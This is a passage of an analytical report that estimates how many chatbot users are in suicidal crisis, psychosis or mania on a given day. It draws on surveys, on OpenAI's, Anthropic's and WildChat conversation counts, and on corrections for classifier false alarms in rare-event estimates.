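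The user base is also changing. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category of requests, at 28.1%, and that coding has fallen to 4.6%. OpenAI describes its users as increasingly global and diverse. Users in countries with wide adoption probably resemble their own populations more than the early users did, which makes population crisis rates a better fit for them. But a larger share of users now lives in countries with few psychiatric surveys, so applying American or English crisis rates to them is more speculative. If the rates in those countries differ, the selection factor has to correct for the difference.

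### Why depression and chatbot use may go together

Ueda and colleagues used four standard questions to screen their respondents for symptoms of depression and anxiety. People with moderate to severe symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health each week (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.15), after adjustment for age, income, counselling history and other characteristics.

That correlation may arise because distressed people have more to talk about and can use a chatbot even at three in the morning. Heavy use could also make people worse, for example by replacing sleep or time with friends. Or something else could cause both, such as a divorce that leaves a person depressed and with empty evenings. Ueda and colleagues questioned each person only once, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

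The headcount should include anyone who is suicidal and using ChatGPT today, whether their despair began before or after they started using it.

A more practical problem is that researchers adjust for depression or past counselling to see whether suicidal thoughts have a separate link with chatbot use. Estimating the selection factor requires the unadjusted comparison. If suicidal people use chatbots more because they are depressed, the count should include that extra use, but adjusting for depression removes it.

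### Surveys of mental-health use

McBain and colleagues ran the best survey of young people. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 members of a panel that RAND, a research institute, recruits from random samples of US addresses, and 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 answered. The researchers asked whether respondents had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI. They then asked those who had whether they had ever sought advice from one about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting the answers to match the US population, they estimated that 19.2% of people in this age group, or about 8.2 million, had done so. In a similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, the figure was 13.1%.

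Most of these young people rarely ask for advice. Only 5.8% of those who had ever asked did so daily or almost daily, and another 10.8% did so at least once a week. These groups make up 1.1% and 2.1% of everyone aged 12 to 21. Including less frequent users, roughly 1.5% to 3% of this age group ask a chatbot for such advice on a given day. Few of them can be in suicidal crisis. If crises last a week, about 0.11% of 12- to 17-year-olds are in one on an average day, so even if all of them asked a chatbot for advice, they would be fewer than one in ten of those asking.

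One finding supports a selection factor above 1. Among young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7% had sought advice from a chatbot, compared with 19.2% overall, a ratio of 1.4. However, talking to a doctor about mental health is very different from being in crisis, and the comparison is based on only 54 users among 224 young people.

McBain and colleagues also found that 63.3% of those who sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody about doing so, so parents and clinicians would probably be poor sources for a count. This figure is different from the disclosure share, which concerns what people in crisis tell the chatbot.

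Among the adults surveyed by Ueda and colleagues, 35% used AI for their mental health at least weekly, roughly eleven times the weekly share among McBain's younger respondents. Wording explains some of the gap, because Ueda and colleagues counted ordinary personal difficulties as mental health concerns. The sample probably explains more. Respondents came from a commercial panel whose members take online surveys for money, and they learned from the invitation that the survey was about seeking help for mental health. Seven in ten had seen a mental health professional at some time. Ueda and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as national estimates, and McBain's sample is a safer basis for estimating how many people use chatbots this way.

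### Studies of people in crisis

None of these surveys measured acute crisis on a given day. Ueda and colleagues come closest to a usable comparison because their sample includes people with and without suicidal thoughts, both those who use AI for mental health and those who don't. They asked how often respondents had thought about killing themselves in the past year, and 328 (18.2%) answered "sometimes", "often" or "very often". That is more than three times the 5.3% of US adults in the national survey. Comparing the panel's AI users with the national rate would therefore give a large selection factor that mostly reflects who joins paid panels.

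Comparisons within the panel avoid this. After adjustment, people with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health each week (odds ratio 1.03). The unadjusted figure is somewhat higher. By the paper's counts, at least 120 of the 328 people with suicidal thoughts (37%) were weekly users, compared with 35% of the whole sample. That count includes only people who had also had counselling at some point. Another 127 weekly users had never had counselling, and if one in ten of them had suicidal thoughts, the 37% would rise to about 40%.

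The difference is clearer for heavy use. People with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). The paper describes heavy users as regularly spending hours discussing their mental health with AI, but its definition also includes anyone who discusses it every day, even for a few minutes. Daily users make up 53 of the 99 heavy users. This definition suits a daily count, which depends more on how often people use AI than on how long they use it. An odds ratio of 2.42 corresponds to heavy use by about 10% of people with suicidal thoughts and 4.5% of the rest. If heavy users turn to AI on six days a week and other users on two, people with suicidal thoughts are about 1.3 times as common among those using AI for mental health on a given day as in the whole sample.

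This 1.3 is the best available starting point, but the evidence for it is weak. It describes people who had suicidal thoughts in the past year, most of whom were not in crisis when they answered. It also covers only chatbot use for mental health, while the survey formula counts anyone in crisis who uses a chatbot for any purpose. If suicidal people use chatbots for other purposes, such as recipes and spreadsheets, about as often as everyone else does, the factor for any use is closer to 1.

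People in the worst states might use chatbots less. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, describe help negation, a pattern in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants rated chatbots below friends, family and professionals. Those more inclined to use a chatbot were also more inclined to use anonymous online sources and, after controlling for general willingness to seek help, less inclined to turn to friends. The study doesn't provide a percentage for the formula, because it measured intentions in people who may never have been suicidal, and what people expect to do in a crisis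 is a poor guide to what they actually do.

Varadarajan and colleagues studied people who had already made that choice. Of their 202 participants, 56.9% said they often used AI to cope when their distress became intense. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. For 16.3%, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. These answers make it plausible that some people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone else, and that help negation applies less to chatbots than to doctors.

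However, the study cannot show how common crisis is among users. Participants needed both a recent mental health problem and a history of using AI for support, so the 51.5% figure for suicidal thoughts in the past year results from the entry rules. The study also misses suicidal people who tried a chatbot and gave up, never tried one, or use one only for work. People outside the health system are probably under-represented, since 71.3% of participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

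The main evidence on psychosis is the Tennessee medical-centre study by Bergson and colleagues. Its 28 cases give a minimum for how often clinicians linked worsening psychosis to a chatbot, but not the share of psychotic patients who use one. The study counted patients only if someone asked them about chatbots or they brought them up, and the clinician wrote it down. It misses people with untreated psychosis, who may be the most likely to be acutely ill.

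### Ranges for the selection factor and the disclosure share

The following ranges are wide enough to allow for these gaps. Only the first row draws on a direct comparison between users and non-users.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection factor, suicidal crisis | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Selection factor, active psychosis or mania | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Disclosure share, all three states | 10% | 25% | 50% |

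For suicidal crisis, the middle value comes from the calculation with Ueda's panel. The upper limit is close to the ratio for heavy users alone, who are about 1.8 times as common among people with suicidal thoughts as in the whole sample. The lower limit allows for help negation and for people too unwell to type. Nobody has produced evidence for a value far above 2, and where chatbot use is common, the ceiling also rules out much higher values.

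For psychosis and mania the range is a guess. Severe psychosis often keeps people out of work, and Ueda and colleagues found that people outside the labour force had half the odds of using AI for mental health. Some of the most severely ill are in hospital, perhaps without their phones. Mania, by contrast, could easily increase chatbot use, since a person who sleeps three hours a night and has a grand project has the time and a reason to use one. The two states probably need different factors, but no study yet supports choosing them separately.

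The disclosure share is also mostly a guess. The nearest evidence comes from Varadarajan and colleagues, who asked how important various goals were when using AI for support. Among participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year, 66% rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as very or extremely important. Someone can hold that goal without mentioning suicide, so two thirds is a generous estimate of how many tell the chatbot, even among people who already use it for emotional support. Many people in crisis do not use it that way. In Ueda's panel, about 40% of suicidal people discussed their mental health with a chatbot in a given week. If the same share do so on the day of a crisis, and two thirds of those disclose it, the disclosure share is about 27%.

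Psychosis and mania may show in a conversation without the person deciding to reveal them. Someone who believes the television is sending him messages may ask ChatGPT to decode them and think of it as an ordinary question. On another day he may ask only for a bus timetable. How often each happens is unknown, and finding out would require interviewing people about their symptoms and reading their conversations from the same day, with their consent.

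## What has been counted in real conversations

Counts from conversation records are based on what people typed, so they don't require guessing how many people in crisis reveal it to a chatbot, as survey-based estimates do. OpenAI published the most useful figure in October 2025: the share of ChatGPT users whose messages showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Other researchers and companies have counted much broader kinds of conversation, usually without counting the people who had them.

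### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI published six shares, in three pairs:

- About 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide, and 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts or intent, whether openly or by implication.
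- About 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The last pair covers people who may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone can fit that description for months without being suicidal, psychotic or manic, so a count of acute psychiatric crises should leave this pair out.

OpenAI's two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and milder thoughts of suicide. OpenAI does not give the share of users with suicidal thoughts of any kind or the share of messages with explicit signs of planning.

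For psychosis and mania, both shares use the same loose definition. OpenAI's guide for recognising these states also covers less severe signals, such as isolated delusions, but the company does not explain whether those count towards the 0.07%. It does not separate psychosis from mania. It leaves depression out of this category because its work on suicide and self-harm already covers the most acute cases.

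Where the definitions match, the two shares together show how often the signs appear. If m is the average number of messages per weekly user in a week, then

> flagged messages per flagged user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × m

For psychosis or mania, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.07, or about 0.14. If m is 20, an invented round number, each flagged user has about three flagged messages in the week. For emotional attachment, the figure is four messages. Someone with three flagged messages can show signs on at most three days, so this calculation could narrow the range when converting weekly figures to daily ones. It would fail if OpenAI flags some users because of a whole conversation in which no single message stands out. For suicide, the same calculation gives an upper limit of nearly seven messages, because the message share includes much milder content than the user share. That limit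 doesn't narrow the range, since a week has only seven days.

Rounding makes this calculation imprecise. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range. Rounding affects the shares of users less, since 0.07% could be 0.065% to 0.075%, and 0.15% could be 0.145% to 0.155%. With m at 20, the number of flagged messages per user with signs of psychosis or mania could therefore be from 1.3 to 4.6. OpenAI also does not specify whether the messages it counts include ChatGPT's replies. Including them would roughly double m.

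### OpenAI's caveats and omissions

OpenAI calls the shares an initial analysis and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. It notes that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot when something is this rare. Some users and messages also show more than one kind of risk, so the categories overlap.

The largest omission is the error rate. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. But it does not report what share of flags were false alarms, what share of real cases the system missed, or whether it corrected the published figures for either kind of error. If it did not, 0.15% is the share of users the system flagged, which could be well above or below the share who wrote about planning suicide.

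OpenAI gives no confidence intervals either, and omits the dates of the week and the number of conversations it examined. It does not explain how it classifies a novelist's draft or a question about a suicidal friend. It also gives no breakdown by age, which would have been especially useful because teenagers in the US national survey were nearly three times as likely as adults to have made a suicide plan in the past year.

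More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, so this figure is not an accuracy rate for detecting users in crisis. OpenAI lists their tasks as writing ideal responses, analysing and rating the model's responses, and giving general advice. It does not mention asking them to check whether the flagged users really showed signs of crisis.

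Nobody outside the company has reproduced the figures. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the usage reports that AI companies publish: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools real conversations for outsiders to study.

### Whether OpenAI has updated them

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures for the share of users in crisis. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, covers parental controls, a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact, new tests and lawsuits, but gives no such figure. In September the company released test conversations for measuring how well chatbots respond to people discussing their mental health (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

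OpenAI published its first report on teenagers in October 2026, but the figures that reached the press concern time spent. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives that figure as an average and adds that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a 凤凰网 article that draws on Reuters, reports that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. It doesn't give the share of teenagers showing signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or mania. Low average use doesn't rule out a crisis, since a person can reveal one in a single message.

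The 2025 shares are therefore still the ones to use, although the number of users has grown by half since then. If newer users resemble earlier ones, applying the shares to 1.2 billion weekly users gives 1.8 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, published when the figures first appeared, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new ones within six months or a year to show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. New figures alone could not settle that question. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so a fall in the share of users in crisis might come from a stricter definition. It might also come from a change in who uses ChatGPT. A better chatbot could even raise the share, if people in crisis came to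 trust it more and told it more.

### How messages became people

Press reports soon confused messages with conversations. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 0.05% of conversations showed signs of suicidal ideation or intent, but OpenAI's figure was 0.05% of messages. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations of ten messages each, and five of the 10,000 messages (0.05%) mention suicide. The share of conversations that mention it is 0.1% if all five messages are in the same conversation and 0.5% if each is in a different one. In this example, the share of conversations is two to ten times the share of messages, and calculating it requires knowing how the messages are distributed across conversations.

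Treating the 0.05% as a share of users is a bigger mistake. With 800 million weekly users, that would give 400,000 people with suicidal thoughts. This cannot be right, because OpenAI's own share of users gives 1.2 million people with explicit signs of planning or intent, and everyone who is planning suicide is also thinking about it.

Adding the categories together can overstate the number of people in crisis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* added the three shares of users and got nearly three million people. That total is right only if no user appears in more than one category, but OpenAI warns that some do. If the categories overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million. The sum also includes people who are emotionally attached to ChatGPT but not in crisis.

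Platformer used the correct units, reporting that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania and that 1.2 million were in each of the other two groups. But it described users who "express suicidal intent", while OpenAI wrote more cautiously of indicators of potential planning or intent. Some of those indicators will have come from people who had no such intent.

### What Anthropic has counted

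Anthropic has studied much wider categories of conversation. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) summarises its study of 1 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, the user wanted personal guidance, meaning both information and a view on what to do next. Health and wellness made up 27.2% of these guidance conversations, relationships 12.3% and personal development 6.3%, or about 1.6%, 0.7% and 0.4% of all conversations.

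None of these categories corresponds to a crisis. Health and wellness presumably includes ordinary questions about sleep, but it might also include a message from someone who has hardly slept for a week and feels wonderful, which can be a sign of mania. A suicidal person who wants to talk but doesn't want advice might not be counted under guidance.

Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in its notes on how it classified conversations. It points out that one conversation about trouble at work could include advice on handling a colleague, career coaching and talk of burnout that may be clinically significant. Counting conversations by main topic could put this one under work and miss the illness. Anthropic had people check some of the labels, but only on conversations that users had chosen to share, for instance by sending feedback or reporting a bug. People in crisis may seldom do either,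 so good agreement between the checkers and the labels would be weak evidence that the method recognises a crisis.

Anthropic has also studied conversations that distort users' sense of reality. The share of such conversations measures chatbots' effect on users, so it cannot replace a count of users with psychosis. A chatbot can convince a mentally well person of something false about a colleague, and it can talk with a person who has long-standing delusions without strengthening them.

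A study of ChatGPT use, which Bernaerts and colleagues also summarise, covered about 1 million conversations from some 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025. The broad category of relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%. The closest match in Anthropic's study is relationships plus personal development, at about 1.1%. Differences in the companies' users, the categories or the periods could explain the gap.

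Shares this small are compatible with surveys in which many people say they discuss their mental health with a chatbot, because those people may do so rarely and briefly. In Bernaerts and colleagues' own survey of 181 first-year psychology students in Belgium, 73 (40%) had at some time used a chatbot for mental health support. Only seven did so weekly and none daily, and four in five of the 73 said these conversations usually lasted 15 minutes or less. If the same students used chatbots for coursework every day, mental health would make up very little of their recorded conversations.

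The survey also gives some idea of which companies' counts matter most. Among 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots for mental health support, 86.6% used ChatGPT, 18.8% Gemini, 14.8% Microsoft's Copilot and 2.9% Claude. Seven people used the companion app Replika and two used Character.AI. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, newspapers and lectures. The respondents' average age was 45, so we can infer little about teenagers from the low numbers for companion apps. OpenAI's figures cover the service that most adults like these use, but they cannot be applied to Gemini, Meta AI, Grok or Character.AI, whose users may differ in age and in what they want from a chatbot.

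### The RAND and Harvard count of public conversations

Researchers without access to a company's records can study conversations that users have agreed to make public. McBain and colleagues, at RAND and Harvard, analyzed 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from one such collection, WildChat. A language model scored each conversation 0, 1 or 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, how much the user was seeking help, how much diagnostic or treatment language appeared, and how severe the distress was.

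The broad definition required a score of at least 1 for centrality, and 4.90% of conversations met it (95% confidence interval 4.84% to 4.95%). Only 0.21% (0.20% to 0.22%) met the strict definition, which was limited to real people asking for help. A student's question about the symptoms of schizophrenia could meet the broad definition but not the strict one.

The fourth scale, severity of distress or crisis, comes closest to measuring acute crisis, but the article doesn't report what share of conversations received the highest score on it. The 0.21% can't substitute for that share because it includes people asking for help with exam nerves and could exclude someone who announces a suicide plan without asking for help.

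The confidence intervals are very narrow because the collection is so large, but they account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the classifier. As a check, two human reviewers independently labelled 370 conversations. They agreed on 94% of them, and a third reviewer settled the other 22. Most conversations are plainly not about mental health, so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

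That check doesn't fit the main results well. The published error rates imply that the classifier flagged about 51 of the 370 conversations, or 14%, nearly three times the 4.90% that met the broad definition in the whole collection. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of unrelated conversations there, as it did in the check, those errors alone would account for almost all of the 4.90%. The researchers may have picked the 370 from a different pool or used a looser definition for the check. Either way, the 4.90% figure is much less certain than its interval suggests.

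WildChat also differs from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Its conversations come from a public website that offered free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats recorded and published. These users are probably more interested in AI than most ChatGPT users, and more eager to avoid paying for it. They also know that strangers may read what they type, which gives anyone with suicidal thoughts a strong reason to go elsewhere. Crisis is therefore probably rarer in WildChat than in private conversations, though nobody has measured the difference.

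According to its abstract, the study measures how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots, but the methods section describes no selection by age. The shares it reports therefore apply to everyone in the sample.

McBain and colleagues recommend that future counts separate three levels: crisis or high-risk conversations, conversations framed in clinical terms, and broader emotional or personal ones. OpenAI's figures for suicide and for psychosis or mania belong to the first level, and the shares for guidance and relationships belong to the third. The researchers' own strict definition can include conversations from all three levels, because it depends on whether someone asks for help, not on how ill they are.

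### MHUsage

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, released MHUsage, a dataset on how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic when it tested how chatbots respond to people in crisis.

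MHUsage could therefore help answer questions about how people write, such as whether they mention suicide outright or only hint at it. Estimating how common mental health conversations are also requires the total number of conversations or users in the period the companies scanned. Transluce's announcement gives neither that total nor the share of traffic that involved mental health.

Transluce also released SimMH-Chat, a set of more than 50,000 transcripts that is even less suitable for estimating how many users are in crisis. The transcripts come from 157 invented users, many of them designed as difficult cases, so the number who are suicidal or psychotic reflects Transluce's choices. They are useful for studying how chatbots respond.

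### Which shares can be compared

| Source | Unit | Window | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Messages | Presumably the same week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Users | One week | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages | Presumably the same week | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% |
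| OpenAI | Users | One week | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages | Presumably the same week | Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% |
| ChatGPT study, cited by Bernaerts and colleagues | Conversations | May 2024 to July 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic study, cited by Bernaerts and colleagues | Conversations | March to April 2026 | Personal guidance | About 6% |
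| McBain and colleagues | Conversations | Not given | A real person seeking help for a psychological problem | 0.21% |
| McBain and colleagues | Conversations | Not given | Any mental health content | 4.90% |

OpenAI's three shares of users are comparable with one another, as are its three shares of messages, because they cover the same service and the same length of time. The share of users can also be compared with the share of messages for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment, but not for suicide, because the definition differs between the two. The two WildChat shares are comparable because they differ only in definition.

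OpenAI's 0.15% and McBain and colleagues' 0.21% are not comparable. OpenAI's figure is the share of people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, while McBain and colleagues' is the share of conversations in which someone wants help with any psychological problem. The numbers are close by coincidence, so neither corroborates the other.

OpenAI detected explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in about twice as many ChatGPT users as signs of psychosis or mania. But the surveys suggest that more people are actively psychotic on an average day than are planning suicide. People with psychosis may use ChatGPT less, or their messages may show signs of it less often. OpenAI's system may also miss more of them, since a delusion can read like an ordinary claim about the world. Or it may raise more false alarms about suicide, since the subject also comes up in fiction, song lyrics and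 worry about friends.

Only the 0.07% of weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania and the 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning or intent have a suitable unit and definition for counting people in acute psychiatric crisis. The combined share would be 0.15% if everyone in the first group were also in the second, and 0.22% if nobody were. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is 1.8 to 2.6 million people a week, before any correction for classifier error.

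## How detection errors distort the count of a rare event

OpenAI's estimates of 0.15% and 0.07% come from a detection system, and even a system that is almost always right can badly misestimate shares this small. If 0.15% of conversations show a crisis, conversations without one outnumber them by more than 600 to one. Wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of the conversations without a crisis can produce as many flags as the real crises do.

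### How false alarms fill the count

If 150 of 100,000 conversations (0.15%) show a crisis, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% catches 120 of them and misses 30. The number of false alarms among the other 99,850 depends on the classifier's specificity.

| Specificity | Crises caught | False alarms | Share flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.97% | 120 | 30 | 0.15% | 80% |
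| 99.9% | 120 | 100 | 0.22% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 120 | 499 | 0.62% | 19% |
| 95% | 120 | 4,993 | 5.1% | 2% |

At 99.97% specificity, the flagged share is correct only because 30 false alarms happen to offset the 30 missed crises. At 99.5%, less than half a percentage point lower, the count is about four times the true number. Sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 80% to 100% would add only 30 flags to any row.

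Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a raw count is too high whenever the true share is below the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (99.9% specificity) and a miss rate of 20% (80% sensitivity) therefore overcounts anything rarer than about 0.5%, or one in 200.

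Counting users instead of conversations raises the false-alarm rate, because a classifier can misread any of a user's many messages. Suppose it reads 20 messages a week from each user and flags one in every 10,000 harmless messages. If the errors are independent, it will flag about 0.2% of users who show no sign of crisis, which is more than OpenAI's total figure of 0.15%. In practice, the errors would cluster among certain users, such as a novelist who might set off ten false alarms in a week, so the share of users wrongly flagged would be lower.

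### The Rogan–Gladen correction

W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a short derivation. The flagged share consists of the true cases that the classifier catches and the other conversations that it wrongly flags:

> flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

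Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

> flagged share = (1 − specificity) + true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true share gives

> true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate. In the 99.5% row, this is 0.619% − 0.5% = 0.119%, and dividing by 0.795 gives the true share of 0.15%.

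The correction is exact if the error rates are exact, but a small mistake in the specificity can make it badly wrong when the flagged share is close to the false-alarm rate. If the true specificity is still 99.5% but the company believes it is 99.4%, the corrected share falls to 0.02%. If the company believes it is 99.6%, the corrected share is 0.28%, and at 99.3% it is below zero. Measuring a specificity of 99.5% to within a tenth of a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 conversations that people have read and labelled as non-crisis.

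Edwards and colleagues' own example is HIV, a much more common condition. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test. The test's error rates came from a separate validation study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for these errors reduced the 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if that one person had tested negative, and below zero if one more person without HIV had tested positive.

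For rare events, most of the human labelling should therefore go to non-crisis conversations. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between crisis and non-crisis conversations to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible. For the 99.5% row, their variance formula gives the narrowest interval with more than 100 labelled non-crisis conversations for every labelled crisis conversation.

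Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does when estimating how many people have antibodies to a disease. This avoids an impossible figure but hides a useful warning. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed share. The usual cause is too few labels or labels from the wrong population. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendation systems, the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero.

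### Correcting the WildChat count

The study of public ChatGPT conversations by McBain and colleagues is a good test because it reports both error rates, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Applied to the 4.90% of conversations that met the broad definition, the correction gives

> (4.90% + 95% − 100%) ÷ (0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.12%

So the corrected share is roughly zero. Rounding could shift it from −0.7%, if specificity were 94.5%, to 0.5%, if it were 95.5%. The small validation sample adds more uncertainty. It probably contained about 17 false alarms among 331 unrelated conversations, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 3% to 8%. Even if the error rates applied to the whole collection, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 2%.

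The true share is above zero, because the human reviewers found mental health conversations. A positive predictive value of 67%, combined with the published error rates, implies that about 39 of the 370 conversations they read (10%) were true cases.

What those 370 conversations imply about the whole collection depends on how the researchers chose them:

- If they are a random sample of the collection, labelled under the broad definition, the human labels alone put the true share at about 10%, and the classifier is unnecessary.
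- If the researchers deliberately included extra flagged conversations, the predictive values carry over to the collection but the sensitivity and specificity do not. About 67% of the flagged 4.90% and 1.6% of the rest would be true cases, for a total of about 4.8%.
- If only the sensitivity and specificity carry over, the answer is roughly zero.

The paper describes the sample as randomly selected, but 14% of the sample was flagged, compared with 4.90% of the collection, and chance cannot explain that gap. The reviewers also gave each conversation a single yes-or-no label for whether it was related to mental health, which may not match either definition used for the published shares. The 4.90% may be about right, but the validation doesn't establish that.

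The paper reports no error rates for the strict definition, under which 0.21% of conversations were flagged. False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so at most about 0.21% of the conversations that don't meet the definition can be false alarms, and the specificity must be at least about 99.79%. Even so, most of the 1,317 flagged conversations could be false alarms.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users if that is the raw flagged share. With a sensitivity of 80% and no false alarms, the true share would be 0.19%. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9% per user, it would be 0.06%. Outsiders cannot choose between these figures without error rates from OpenAI.

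### Error rates from one set of messages may not fit another

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when crises are more or less common in the new data than in the labelled data, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated comparisons between two AI models, using error rates measured on one to correct the scores of both. When the error rates differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The same could happen if a company used last year's error rates to correct both last year's and this year's crisis shares before comparing them.

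Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, found that a filter's specificity differed between two sets of messages. Most of them work for Verily, which makes the filter. On Verily's own set of 1,800 simulated messages, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On 794 mental health messages from an NVIDIA dataset, sensitivity was almost the same (98.2%), but specificity fell to 85.9%. If 0.15% of messages were true crises, the filter would flag 0.9% of all messages at the higher specificity and 14% at the lower one.

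The difference probably comes from the messages that didn't involve a crisis. In Verily's set, these concerned things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a suicide threat. The NVIDIA messages came from a part of the dataset about suicide and self-harm, so even the harmless ones are likely to mention the subject. ChatGPT's traffic contains far more recipes and code than either set, so a detector's specificity there could well be higher than both figures, but it has to be measured on that traffic.

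OpenAI's public moderation model, which may not be the system behind its published shares, changed even more between the two sets. Its specificity fell from 99.9% to 89.9%, while its sensitivity rose from 41.9% to 88.2%. Fiedler recommends checking that sensitivity plus specificity minus one is not too small, but a filter can pass this check and still be wrong in most of its flags when the event is rare. Verily's filter scores 0.98 out of a possible 1 on Verily's own data, yet about five in six of its flags would be wrong at a true share of 0.15%.

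### Errors that no formula removes

The Rogan–Gladen correction works only for errors that appear in the labelled data in the same proportions as in the conversations being counted. Fiction, student essays and questions about a relative tend to cause false alarms, and their share of conversations can change with the school term or a popular television drama. A specificity measured in August may therefore be wrong by November.

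Missed disclosures lower the count. Only 8.6% of the crisis messages in Verily's set use slang or masked language such as "unalive". The rest state the risk directly, so a sensitivity of 99% on this set mostly measures how well the filter detects explicit statements. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in code, the chatbot interpreted it correctly, but the app's separate safety classifier did not react. A reviewer who saw only the later messages would probably have missed the disclosure too. If human labellers miss a disclosure, it doesn't count as a miss when researchers calculate sensitivity, so the correction cannot restore it. Jokes cause errors in both directions, because someone who is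 serious may use exactly the same words as someone who is joking.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen teen accounts linked to parents, and no parental alert followed. The system may have detected these messages but not classified them as serious enough for an alert, so the test doesn't measure the system's sensitivity.

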